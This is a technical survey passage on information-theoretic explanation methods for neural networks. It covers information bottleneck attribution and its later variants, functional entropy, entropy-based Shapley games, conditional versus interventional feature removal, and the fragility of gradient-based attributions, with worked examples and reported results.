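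The method has two versions. The per-sample version fits λ separately for each image. It starts with λ at about 0.993, so nearly everything passes, and takes ten optimisation steps, each using ten copies of the image with different noise. It also blurs λ slightly across neighbouring positions, because the fit otherwise produces a grid pattern. The readout version trains a small second network on the whole training set to predict λ from activations at several depths, and can then explain a new image without fitting. To make the heatmap, both versions sum the divergences over all channels at each position and enlarge the result to the size of the image. The heatmap's values are in bits, unlike Reveal-IG's scores.

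### The charge for one activation

Since P(Z|R) and Q(Z) are both normal, the divergence for a single activation r has a simple formula. With u = (r − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations from the mean, the charge in bits is

[ −ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²u²)/2 − ½ ] / ln 2

At λ = 0 the measured information is 0. At λ = 0.5 it is 0.64 bits for an activation one standard deviation from its mean and 0.46 bits for one at its mean. The value at the mean is above zero because halving the noise reveals that the activation is close to average. As λ approaches 1, the measured information grows without limit, consistent with the infinite information of the noiseless network.

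The class does not appear in this formula. Two activations with the same λ and u receive the same score, even if the later layers use them differently. The prediction affects the scores only through the choice of λ.

In the same example, suppose the activation is normally distributed across images and λ is always 0.5. Signal and noise then have equal variance, so the true mutual information is ½ log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits. The bound is 0.64 bits. The excess of 0.14 bits is the divergence of P(Z) from Q(Z), which arises because mixing the signal with independent noise gives Z half the variance of Q(Z).

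### The results in 2020

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with other methods on the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VGG-16. In one test, they replaced square image tiles, once starting with the highest-scoring tiles and once with the lowest-scoring, and measured the area between the two class-probability curves. In another, they took an object's bounding box of n pixels and counted how many of the n highest-scoring pixels lay inside it.

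| Method | Tile test, ResNet-50 | Tile test, VGG-16 | Box test, ResNet-50 | Box test, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| IG | 0.424 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA, readout | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| IBA, per-sample | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |

The tile scores above use 14 × 14 pixel tiles. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer, was the only other method to beat the per-sample version of IBA in any of the six test settings, which included smaller tiles. But Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's hyperparameters on the tile test itself, while the other methods used the values their inventors recommended. IBA's much larger lead on the box test is harder to explain by tuning. However, methods score higher on that test when they agree with people's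 idea of where the object is, and a network may rely on the background.

### What the number of bits depends on

The bound holds even if the normal approximation is inaccurate, because the last term in the identity is non-negative for any Q. A poor approximation only makes the bound looser. How loose it is can vary between activations, and correlations between them loosen it further. If two activations are exact copies and each has λ = 0.5 with independent noise, their bounds add up to 1.28 bits, but together they convey only ½ log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits.

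More seriously, the bound applies to an average over images, but a heatmap shows one image. The exact single-image counterpart is the divergence of P(Z|r) from P(Z), one of the measures that neuroscientists use for a single stimulus. In the example with λ = 0.5, an activation at its mean has an exact divergence of 0.14 bits and a score of 0.46 bits. At three standard deviations from the mean, the exact divergence is 3.39 bits and the score is only 2.08 bits. The score falls below the exact divergence beyond about 1.3 standard deviations, so it is not an upper bound for a single activation.

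Schulz and colleagues describe bits as an absolute frame of reference that allows comparisons between images and between models. Their own figures for ResNet-50 show that the amount of information depends strongly on β. In the table, k is the number of activations in the layer, and the information loss is an average per activation. Without a bottleneck, the network's accuracy is 76.0 per cent.

| β | Information loss, per-sample | Accuracy, per-sample | Information loss, readout | Accuracy, readout |
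|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% | 0.628 | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100.0% | 0.222 | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.079 | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.023 | 30.2% |

The per-sample version assigns about 28 times as much information at the lowest β as at the highest, and information theory does not determine which β is right. The choice of layer also matters, because deeper layers have coarser maps and the normal approximation fits early layers less well. Two heatmaps in bits are therefore comparable only if they use the same layer, β and method of fitting λ.

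The accuracy columns show that, at β = 10/k, the noisy network is right 98.4 per cent of the time and the deployed network only 76.0 per cent. The fitted noise therefore turns a wrong answer into a right one for at least 22 per cent of the images, because the per-sample fit uses the correct label and can suppress evidence against it. The heatmap for such an image explains a prediction that the deployed network does not make. The readout network chooses λ without the label, and at the same β its accuracy falls below that of the original network. Part of the per-sample version's success therefore comes from information about the label that entered through the choice of λ.

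### What zero bits guarantees

The main appeal of IBA is its guarantee that if a region's information loss is zero, information from that region was not necessary for the prediction, because the noisy network reached the prediction without any information from the activations there. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still use the region when there is no noise.

The difference matters whenever evidence is redundant. If a picture shows two dogs and either is enough for the label "dog", the fit can keep one and replace the other with noise. The second dog then scores zero bits, although the deployed network may respond to both. Another run could keep the second dog and discard the first. A map that scores each region separately does not show that the network can do without either dog but not without both.

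Evidence against the class can also score close to zero. Suppose a photograph of a dog includes a cat that lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.6. Covering the cat with noise improves IBA's objective, so the cat's score ends up close to zero, even though the cat had a large effect on the deployed network. IBA's scores are divergences, which are never negative, so they cannot mark a region as evidence against the prediction.

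The guarantee also applies to activations rather than pixels. An activation in the middle of a convolutional network depends on a wide patch of the image, and neighbouring patches overlap, so information from a pixel can reach the output through a neighbouring position even if the position corresponding to that pixel carries only noise. The guarantee is also only approximate, because the method computes λ with a sigmoid function, which never reaches exactly 0.

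### Later versions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, tried to move the measurement from a hidden layer to the pixels. IBA does not work well in early layers because the normal approximation overestimates the information there, so the fit removes too much. In their example, the network had recognised a broom, but the broom faded from the heatmap as the bottleneck moved towards the input, and the remaining information spread evenly over the picture.

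Zhang and colleagues' method, InputIBA, has three steps. It first runs ordinary IBA in a deep layer, where the approximation is better. It then trains a generator to find a mask on the input that produces the same distribution of deep activations as the noisy layer. Finally, it uses this mask as the starting assumption for a second bottleneck, placed on the input itself. The method scores every pixel and also works for networks without a spatial layout, such as the recurrent network for film reviews on which they tested it.

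InputIBA starts from a generator's mask that already contains information about the image, so its bits measure only what the final mask reveals beyond the generator's mask. For a pixel one standard deviation from its mean, with a final λ of 0.5, the formula in Zhang and colleagues gives 0.64 bits if the generator's mask blocks the pixel entirely, 0.26 bits if it lets half of the pixel through, and 0 if it lets all of it through.

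In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020), Jiang, Tang and colleagues applied the per-sample method to BERT, a language model. They placed the bottleneck after the ninth of twelve layers and removed the 11 per cent of words and word fragments with the highest scores. On film reviews, the probability of the target class fell by 0.229 for IBA and 0.090 for IG. IBA also had the largest drop on three of the other four test sets, but on news articles its drop was the smallest of the three methods, at 0.029 compared with 0.036 for IG.

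Layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most meaningful scores. In layer 1, each position still mainly represents its own word, but by layer 9 the model has repeatedly mixed information between positions, so the bits at a word's position may come from other words. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) applies the same approach to video.

For models that match images with captions, *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) removed the need for a class label. Its method keeps the parts of the image that help predict the caption's representation, and vice versa. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object that such methods vary between runs, depend heavily on β and produce no negative scores. They instead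 multiply all activations z by a single λ, add noise of variance σ² and let σ² shrink to zero.

This removes the randomness, but the method can no longer measure information, because their bound is proportional to λ²‖z‖²/σ², which goes to infinity for every λ above 0 as σ² goes to 0. The method is left with the straight path λz from zero to the actual activations, which is IG's path with a zero baseline inside the network. It therefore brings back the choice of baseline that noise was supposed to avoid.

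The most recent of these versions, *TIB* (Huang, Liu and Jiao, 2026), drops the assumption, made by earlier bottlenecks for image–caption models, that all captions describe their images equally reliably. *TIB* points out that many captions in large datasets describe their images badly or not at all. An image and an unrelated caption can still be statistically associated, and a bottleneck that has to preserve that association will highlight something in the image anyway.

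Their tempered bottleneck estimates a variance for each image-caption pair. A high variance weakens the pressure to fit the caption and increases the noise that replaces masked activations. An extra penalty stops the variance from growing without limit. On images with known object outlines, the overlap between heatmap and object was 16.3 per cent for matching captions, compared with 14.2 per cent for the 2023 method. For deliberately altered captions, the figures were 11.8 and 8.7 per cent. The spread between random seeds fell by about half.

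The evidence that these gains come from handling mismatches is mixed. Huang and colleagues measured the share of cases in which the model became more confident when it saw only the highlighted regions. Using a fixed variance lowered this share by 4.2 percentage points for matching captions and 4.1 points for altered ones, so the learned variance helped about equally in both cases. But reversing the learned variances lowered it by 3.4 points for matching captions and 8.4 points for altered ones.

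The learned variance also weakens the information-theoretic interpretation. A completely masked activation should reveal nothing about the input, but here it becomes noise whose variance depends on the input. All activations share the same variance, so one could estimate it quite precisely from a layer with many masked activations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may leak information.

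### Shifted inputs

IBA passes the shift test that IG fails with a fixed baseline. If the first-layer biases cancel the shift exactly, the hidden activations and their means and standard deviations do not change. The loss that IBA minimises is therefore the same function of λ before and after the shift. For any such shift, including a cross or a cat, the heatmaps differ only because of random noise, and they are identical if both runs use the same random numbers.

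Any method that uses only hidden activations and the layers after them shows this agreement, whatever it measures, so the agreement is not due to measuring information. InputIBA works on the pixels, and its information penalty depends on the difference between a pixel and its mean. The penalty stays the same as long as the user recalculates the mean from the shifted data and also shifts the generator's starting values.

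### Networks trained with limited information

IBA adds noise to a network that was trained without it. Murphy (2026) argues in *From independent patches to coordinated attention* that this casts doubt on the faithfulness of such methods, and adds the noise during training instead. The experiments use small vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between patches only through components called attention heads. The output of each of the model's 36 heads passes through a noisy channel, and the training loss includes a penalty for the information transmitted.

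Varying the information penalty β produces a range of models. A model without attention classifies 69.2 per cent of the test images correctly, and the unmodified model 78.2 per cent. Sending about one nat for every ten patches raises accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and sending about one nat per patch adds roughly 2 more. Without any penalty, the noisy models come within about a point of the unmodified one.

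At the highest information penalty in the study, only one head remains active, and it appears to mark patches that resemble others in the image. To test this, Murphy copied a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places and found that the head's signal for it grew with the number of copies. Three models trained from different seeds all developed such a head, and the information their heads carried agreed closely. By contrast, retraining an ordinary network often changes which features it relies on. However, the close agreement is for models with a single active head. At a lower penalty, 14 heads are active and their functions are harder to identify.

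In these models, Murphy measures the same network that makes the predictions, rather than a noisy substitute for it. The information penalty is still an upper bound, calculated relative to a chosen normal distribution. It measures the information patches receive from one another, not how much each pixel contributed to the output. The approach also cannot explain a network that is already in use, because it requires training a new one for each penalty weight.

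### Functional entropy and functional Fisher information

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2022), in *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation*, add noise to the input and ask how much the model's output varies as a result. Let f(z) be the probability of one class for a noisy input z, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the actual input x. The functional entropy of f is

Ent(f) = E[f(z) ln f(z)] − E[f(z)] ln E[f(z)]

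Functional entropy is never negative, and it is zero only if f is constant. Output entropy, however, can be high even when f is constant. If a model gives one of two classes a probability of 0.5 for every noisy input, its output entropy is 1 bit but its functional entropy is 0. If the probability is 0.9 for half of the noisy inputs and 0.1 for the rest, the functional entropy is 0.184 nats.

Functional entropy is still linked exactly to Shannon's theory, because the functional entropies of all classes add up to the mutual information between the noisy input and a label drawn from the model's probabilities. In the example, the other class also contributes 0.184 nats, for a total of 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits. The noise supplies the distribution over inputs that a single fixed input lacks. *Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers* (2020) had already used functional entropy in training, to stop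 models with several kinds of input from relying on only one.

The logarithm of an average is hard to estimate from samples, so Gat and colleagues use a different quantity, the functional Fisher information:

J(f) = E[ ‖∇f(z)‖² / f(z) ]

The two are linked by the log-Sobolev inequality. For independent noise of variance 1 in each feature, it states that

Ent(f) ≤ ½ J(f)

Gat and colleagues extend this to correlated noise with covariance matrix Σ by replacing ‖∇f‖² with ∇fᵀΣ∇f. They show that the two sides are equal for f(z) = eᶻ, but a probability cannot equal eᶻ for all z, because eᶻ exceeds 1 when z is positive.

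The squared length of the gradient is a sum over features, so J divides into one score per feature. With independent noise, the score of feature i is the average of (∂f/∂zᵢ)²/f. The inequality limits only the total, so it does not imply that a feature with a larger share of J has a larger share of the functional entropy.

A model with a rapid ripple shows how far apart they can be. Let

f(z₁, z₂) = 0.5 + 0.01 sin(100z₁) + 0.4 tanh(z₂)

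and let x be (0, 0). The first feature never moves the probability by more than 0.01 from where the second puts it, while the second can move it by almost 0.4 in either direction. But the ripple is steep, so the first feature scores 1.46 and the second 0.17. The functional entropy is about 0.07 nats, and removing the ripple would change it by less than 0.0001. The bound of 0.81 nats is more than ten times too high. It even exceeds 0.37 nats, the largest functional entropy that any class probability can have.

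Correlated noise can also make a feature's contribution negative, which has no obvious meaning as an amount of information. This can happen because the contribution is the feature's own gradient multiplied by a weighted sum of all the gradients. With a correlation of 0.9 and gradients of 1 and −0.5, the two contributions at that point are 0.55 and −0.20 before division by f, although their total is still positive.

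Gat and colleagues also give a version for a subset of features, in which the subset's conditional Fisher information bounds the functional entropy of the whole model. Their proof takes the gradient with respect to all features. If the gradient covers only the subset, the inequality fails for a model that depends only on the other features, because the bound is 0 but the functional entropy is positive.

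They tested the method by masking features in order from least to most important and measuring how long the model kept its original prediction. They compared it with three other methods that average gradients over noisy inputs. On speech commands, the area under the curve was 76.3, compared with 49.2 for the best alternative. The corresponding figures were 79.4 and 76.3 on film reviews, and 65.1 and 65.0 on small photographs. For a transformer that classified reviews, the method gave almost identical scores to every word.

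A comparison with SmoothGradSQ, an older method that averages squared gradients, helps identify the source of these gains. On images, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with those of SmoothGradSQ when computed without the covariance matrix, and 0.13 when computed with it. Dividing by f, as the information theory requires, therefore hardly changes the ranking of features in images, and almost all of the difference from SmoothGradSQ comes from the correlations between pixels.

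## Information carried by subsets of features

Noise leaves an observer partly informed about every feature, while other methods model an observer who knows some features exactly and nothing about the rest. The information in a set of features is how much the observer's uncertainty about the outcome changes when the observer learns their values. This change, measured in bits, can serve as the worth v(S) of a set S, and the Shapley value then divides the total among the features.

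### Scores in bits for one prediction

Watson and colleagues compare several definitions of v(S), which they call games. For a given input x, let p_S be the distribution of the outcome Y for an observer who knows only the features in S. This distribution is p₀ when the observer knows none of the features and pₓ when the observer knows all of them.

| Game | Worth of a set S | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|
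| Divergence | −D(pₓ‖p_S) | D(pₓ‖p₀) |
| Cross-entropy | −H(pₓ) − D(pₓ‖p_S) | D(pₓ‖p₀) |
| Information gain | −H(p_S) | H(p₀) − H(pₓ) |
| Local entropy | H(p_S) | H(pₓ) − H(p₀) |
| Averaged entropy | Average final entropy of all inputs that share the values in S | H(pₓ) minus the average final entropy of all inputs |

The sums follow from a general property of Shapley values, which always add up to the worth of the full set minus the worth of the empty set. The divergence and cross-entropy games give identical scores because their worths differ only by H(pₓ), which is the same for every set and cancels when the worth without a feature is subtracted from the worth with it. Local entropy is information gain with the sign reversed. An older method, LossSHAP, measures how surprising the true label is to the observer, so it needs labelled data. The cross-entropy game avoids this by averaging the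 surprise over all possible labels, weighted by their probabilities under pₓ.

An example with one feature shows how much the games can differ. Suppose X equals 1 in 80 per cent of cases, and Y equals 1 with probability 0.75 if X = 1 and 0.5 if X = 0. Before learning X, the observer gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.7, so the entropy of Y is 0.881 bits. Learning that X = 0 raises the entropy to 1 bit.

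| Game | Score if X = 0 | Score if X = 1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.126 | 0.009 | 0.032 |
| Information gain | −0.119 | 0.070 | 0.032 |
| Averaged entropy | 0.151 | −0.038 | 0 |

The information-gain score is negative because observing X = 0 makes the outcome harder to guess. The divergence is still positive because the observation changes the prediction. With a single feature, the divergence and information-gain games are two of the single-stimulus measures that Bezzi compared, so both average to the mutual information. The averaged-entropy game compares the uncertainty in this case with the average uncertainty, so its scores average to zero.

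Watson and colleagues introduce these games with an example in which ordinary Shapley values miss a feature's influence. X and Z are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is normally distributed with mean X and variance Z². If v(S) is the expected value of Y, X gets all the credit and Z gets none, although Z determines how far Y is likely to fall from its mean. In the averaged-entropy game, X scores 0 and Z scores log₂ z + 1.44 bits, which is −1.88 bits for z = 0.1 and +1.29 bits for z = 0.9.

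Information gain assigns credit to both features. Once the observer knows that Z = 0.1, learning X removes about 1.5 more bits of uncertainty about Y. For each possible value of X, the averaged-entropy game computes the entropy that would remain if the observer knew that value, then averages the results. It does not capture the reduction from learning X because it never measures the observer's uncertainty with X unknown.

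### Information that exists only in combination

Let Y again record whether two independent fair coins, X₁ and X₂, differ (the XOR function). Neither coin alone provides any information about Y, but together they provide 1 bit. Now suppose instead that X₂ and Y are both exact copies of X₁.

| Information credited to each coin | XOR | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| When it joins first | 0 | 1 |
| When it joins last | 1 | 0 |
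| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley values are the same whether the coins are copies or combined by XOR. Yet an analyst who skips measuring one coin loses no information about Y if they are copies, and all of it under XOR. Methods that test features one at a time also fail. Adding single features to an empty set gives both coins a score of 0 under XOR, and removing single features from the full set gives both a score of 0 if they are copies. The averaged-entropy game also gives both coins 0 under XOR, because knowing both always determines Y.

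### Conditional independence

Watson and colleagues prove a theorem that links four of the games to conditional independence. In every game except averaged entropy, feature j adds nothing to the set S at any input if and only if Y is independent of feature j given the features in S. For the contribution to be zero at a single input, it is enough that Y is independent of feature j given the particular values of the features in S. For example, if Y is the larger of two binary features, learning one of them adds nothing once the other is known to be 1.

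At a single input, a contribution of zero does not prove independence. In their counterexample, X and Z are fair coins and Y equals 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.2Z. Suppose both coins are 1, so that the final probability is 0.5. Learning X first moves the observer's probability from 0.4 to 0.6. In the divergence game, X then contributes

0.5 log₂(0.6/0.4) + 0.5 log₂(0.4/0.6) = 0

The entropy is also the same at 0.4 and 0.6, so information gain is 0 as well. X contributes 0.126 bits in the divergence game if it joins after Z, so its Shapley value is 0.063. The Shapley value of Z is −0.033, so individual divergence scores can be negative even though their sum cannot.

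The theorem states that the distributions that produce exact cancellation have measure zero, but Watson and colleagues concede that near-cancellation may be common in finite samples. They also acknowledge that Shapley values make the link to independence less clear because they average contributions over many sets.

The theorem does not cover the averaged-entropy game because, in the normal example, Y depends on X but X contributes nothing at any input. Watson and colleagues still use this game in their experiments. It needs only one estimate of uncertainty for a complete input, whereas the other games need the distribution of Y for each of the 2ᵈ sets of known features.

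### Finding the source of uncertainty

Watson and colleagues tested whether the scores can locate a covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs after training. They used four public two-class datasets, on breast cancer, diabetes, radar signals from the ionosphere, and sonar. For each dataset, they trained a model of 50 decision trees on 80 per cent of the data, then added a little Gaussian noise to one randomly chosen feature in the remaining 20 per cent. The perturbed feature received large positive or negative scores, although its values rarely left the range seen in training. They plotted the results for these four cases but did not report a detection rate or compare the scores with ordinary Shapley values.

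In another experiment, they generated data with ten features, five of which affected only the mean of the outcome and five only its variance, so the features relevant to each were known. They trained one model for the mean and another for the variance, with 2,000 training examples, and measured the width of the range containing the middle 90 per cent of each feature's scores. In the variance model, this width was at least 0.53 for every feature that affected the variance and at most 0.18 for the others. The separation was clearer in the mean model, where the width was at least 3.57 for every feature that affected the mean and at most 0.27 for the others.

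*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) turned shift tests into a metric. The test shifts one feature to four standard deviations above its mean and measures how far it rises in the ranking of features by their contribution to uncertainty. A feature that climbs from tenth place to third scores 0.7, and one that falls gets a negative score. On wine-quality data with 11 features, IG averaged 0.72 and a sampling version of Shapley values averaged −0.50.

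Schiller and colleagues explain variance instead of entropy, so this result does not refute the entropy games. They run a network many times with random units switched off, explain each run, and use the variance of each feature's score as its contribution to the uncertainty. Random sampling in the explanation method adds its own variance, so they expected Shapley sampling to do badly. On handwritten digits, where they inverted patches of pixels, all four methods they tested, including IG, scored below zero.

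A shift test also relies on the tester's expectation that the perturbed feature matters. If the model ignores that feature, a faithful explanation of the model's uncertainty should not change.

### Uncertainty about several outputs

A forecast of tomorrow's temperature may have one value for each hour, and these values are uncertain both individually and jointly. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* extends the averaged-entropy game to ordered outputs Y₁, …, Y_T at three levels. These explain the entropy of each output on its own (marginal), of each output given the earlier ones (sequential), and of all outputs together (joint).

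Joint entropy is the sum of the sequential entropies, so a feature's sequential scores add up to its joint score, but its marginal scores generally do not. The sum of the marginal scores minus the joint score is the feature's contribution to total correlation, the amount by which the sum of the marginal entropies exceeds the joint entropy.

Suppose two outputs are normal with variance 1, and a feature raises their correlation from 0 to 0.92. Each output's entropy stays the same, but their joint entropy falls by 1.35 bits. The paper tests this kind of effect with four outputs and four features, one of which controls only the correlation. That feature scored exactly zero at the marginal level but had the largest negative contribution at the sequential level. A feature that controlled only the mean scored zero at every level.

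One model predicted bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks per day. Whether it was a working day strongly affected the predicted number of rentals, but not the joint uncertainty across the blocks. The reverse was true of the temperature and humidity at 6 a.m. On one weekend day, the morning temperature lowered the joint uncertainty while making the blocks more dependent on one another.

The paper also compares two forecasters of electricity use, DeepAR and Chronos, whose average errors were almost equal (0.127 and 0.130). Dependence between outputs made up a much larger share of the attribution for Chronos than for DeepAR. That share is less certain, because the two methods of estimating entropy gave substantially different values for Chronos.

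All of these experiments fill in the unknown features with values from randomly chosen training examples, regardless of the known features. This matters when features are correlated.

### A feature that the model ignores

A feature can carry information about a model's output without affecting it, as in Ay and Polani's coin example. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example with two binary features that share a hidden cause. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and x₂ agrees with x₁ with probability p. If p is 0.9 and both values of x₁ are equally common, x₂ has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the output, even though changing x₂ in the input never changes the output.

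Whether x₂ receives credit depends on how a method removes features. Conditional removal averages the model's output over inputs that actually have the known values:

F(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Interventional removal keeps the known values fixed and draws the remaining features, X_R, from the whole population:

F(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

When only x₂ = 1 is known, conditional removal gives 0.9 because x₁ is probably 1 as well. Interventional removal gives 0.5, the same as when no features are known. The Shapley values for the input (1, 1) are shown below, both for the prediction and for information gain in bits.

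| Removal | x₁, prediction | x₂, prediction | x₁, bits | x₂, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interventional | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional removal, and Sarpong and Commey summarise both sides. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional removal for almost all purposes, because conditional removal confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional removal in risk management, because interventional removal tests the model on inputs that never occur and can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that some of these inputs may even be physically impossible.

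Auditors sometimes want an attribution method to credit a feature that the model does not use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders discriminated by race by refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods. If a lending model does not take race as an input but relies on a proxy such as neighbourhood, conditional removal can still give race a nonzero score.

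*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) therefore argues that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. In its loan experiment, interventional scores were a better guide to changing the model's decision, which is what an applicant cares about. In a study of gene activity, the aim was to find the genes that truly mattered. Conditional scores found more of these genes when the model was sparse, meaning that it relied on a few genes and ignored others correlated with them. Interventional scores improved when the researchers used a different model that spread its weight over correlated genes.

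### When removal scores measure information

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), the longer version of the paper by Covert and colleagues, gives two conditions for interpreting removal scores as information about the true label. The method must use conditional removal, and the model must be optimal, meaning it outputs the true probability of each label given the input. If both hold, F(x_S) is the true probability of the label given the known features. The reduction in surprise about a true label is then its pointwise mutual information with those features, and the average reduction over the dataset is the mutual information between the label and the features.

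No trained model is exactly optimal, so these results hold only approximately. The second condition is unnecessary if the question is about the model's own output. With conditional removal and a label drawn from the model's probabilities, the average reduction in surprise is exactly the mutual information between the known features and that label, however inaccurate the model is. This quantity still does not measure which features the model uses, because the model ignores x₂, yet x₂ shares 0.53 bits with the label.

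The condition on removal rules out many common methods. Setting missing features to zero is consistent only with a population in which every feature is always zero, and a feature that never varies carries no information. Blurring part of an image does not fully remove it, since the result still depends on the original pixels.

Interventional removal can also give results that no real observation could. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, both values are equally common, and the model outputs 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The output is always 0 on real data, so with no features known, the average is 0 and there is no uncertainty. With x₁ known and x₂ drawn from the population, the average is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1 bit. Learning x₁ therefore adds 1 bit of uncertainty, whichever value it has. Observing one value of a feature can raise entropy, as X = 0 did in the earlier example,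 but real observations cannot raise it for every value, because conditional entropy never exceeds unconditional entropy on average.

The contradiction disappears if the method draws every missing feature independently, as Quantitative Input Influence does. The uncertainty then stays at 1 bit until both features are known, when it falls to 0, so each feature receives half a bit. This is a consistent amount of information, but it describes an imaginary population in which the two features are unrelated. Conditional removal gives both features 0, which is correct for the real population but does not show that the model compares them.

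The removal method also affects whether explanations can be reproduced after retraining. Let x₂ again be an exact copy of x₁, and suppose one trained model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂. For the input (1, 1), interventional removal gives Shapley values of (0.5, 0) for the first model and (0, 0.5) for the second, while conditional removal gives (0.25, 0.25) for both. In general, conditional removal makes explanations easier to reproduce because it evaluates a model only on inputs that can occur. Two models whose outputs agree on all such inputs therefore always get the same scores, even if they compute those outputs differently.

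### Re-encoding the features

*Estimating Mutual Information*, which introduced a widely used estimator, gives a short proof that mutual information stays the same under any smooth, invertible re-encoding of each variable separately. Let x′ and y′ be the new versions of x and y. Changing variables multiplies each probability density by a factor, J_X for x and J_Y for y:

p′(x′, y′) = J_X J_Y p(x, y), p′(x′) = J_X p(x), p′(y′) = J_Y p(y)

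Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio p(x, y) / [p(x) p(y)]. Rescaling x and y multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same two factors, which cancel, so the mutual information does not change. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) prove that this also holds when each variable is transformed by any continuous function that never maps two values to one.

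Scores for a single input also stay the same under invertible re-encoding. If x₁ is never negative, an observer who knows x₁² also knows x₁, so the distribution p_S is the same either way. Unlike IG, all the games in Watson and colleagues therefore give the same scores when x₁ is replaced by x₁². Adding a different constant to each pixel is also invertible, so even the cat-shaped shift would leave the exact scores unchanged, with no baseline to adjust. Interventional removal has this property too, provided the analyst re-encodes the population in the same way, so the property is not unique to measures of information.

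Re-encoding a continuous outcome is less safe because it can change some of the scores. Suppose a model predicts the logarithm of a house price with a normal distribution whose mean depends on the features and whose variance is constant. The entropy is the same for every house, so all scores in the averaged-entropy game are zero. If an analyst converts the predictions back to prices, the entropy rises by 1 bit each time the median price doubles, and features that make a house expensive now appear to make its price uncertain. The information-gain scores can also change, but the divergence scores do not, because they depend only on ratios of densities for the outcome.

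The re-encoding must also keep the features separate. *Bayesian forecasting with information theory* (2024) notes that conditional mutual information can change when a re-encoding mixes the variables. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coins and let Y copy X₁, so that X₁ receives 1 bit of information gain and X₂ receives none. Now replace X₁ with a variable U that records whether the coins differ. U and X₂ together still determine both coins, but Y is now the XOR of U and X₂, so the same 1 bit is split equally between them. Converting an image from red, green and blue to brightness and two colour channels also mixes features.

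Researchers have to estimate mutual information from samples, and the estimates can change even when the true value does not. Czyż and colleagues constructed forty test problems with known answers, mostly by re-encoding variables from standard distributions, and ran nine estimators on samples of 10,000 points. One re-encoding, a spiral, rotates each point around the origin by an angle proportional to the square of its distance from the origin. Neural-network estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats for normally distributed variables, but after the spiral re-encoding they were inaccurate even at 2 nats.

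Stretching the tails of the distributions also made the estimates worse. Czyż and colleagues standardised every variable first, so changing a variable's unit or zero point would not have affected their results. Replacing each value with its rank would also remove the effect of any increasing transformation of a single feature, but they found no preprocessing method that was consistently better than the others.

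Estimation is harder still when only a few of many features matter. In problems where two pairs of variables carried all the information, the nearest-neighbour estimator from *Estimating Mutual Information* recovered about 70 per cent of the true mutual information when each side had five dimensions, and about 10 per cent when each had 25. Neural estimators remained stable in these tests. Even a small MNIST image has 784 pixels, far more dimensions than any of the test problems had.

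## Stability under small perturbations and repeated runs

IG scores stay the same under an exact shift of the data if the baseline moves too. That result does not cover a slightly noisy photograph, a second run with another random seed or a retrained network. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered photographs too slightly for people to notice. The networks gave the altered images the same labels, but the attribution maps from plain gradients, DeepLIFT and IG were very different.

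### How an explanation changes while the prediction holds

For a small change η to the input, calculus gives two approximations:

F(x + η) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x)·η and ∇F(x + η) ≈ ∇F(x) + ∇²F(x)η

The first expression gives the new output and the second gives the new gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues trace the fragility to the geometry of the Hessian, ∇²F, which is the matrix of second derivatives. If η is perpendicular to the gradient, the output hardly changes, but the gradient can change a lot where the Hessian is large. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an image perturbed this way as moving along the contour of a decision boundary instead of crossing it.

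A small ripple in a function can change its gradient much more than its output. The function x + 0.01 sin(100x) has the derivative 1 + cos(100x), which falls from 2 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 0.031, while the output rises by only 0.031. Integrated gradients (IG) averages out such ripples along its path.

Averaging does not help when a small change moves the whole path across a kink. For example, for max(x₁, x₂) with the baseline (0, 0), IG gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.99), because x₁ is the larger feature everywhere on the path. At (0.99, 1), IG gives (0, 1). The output is 1 for both inputs, which are only 0.014 apart.

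Both explanations are correct for their inputs, since the model does switch from one feature to the other. The switch does not show up in the output entropy. If the maximum is the log-odds of a two-class model, the log-odds equal α at every point on both paths, so the entropy falls along the same curve for both.

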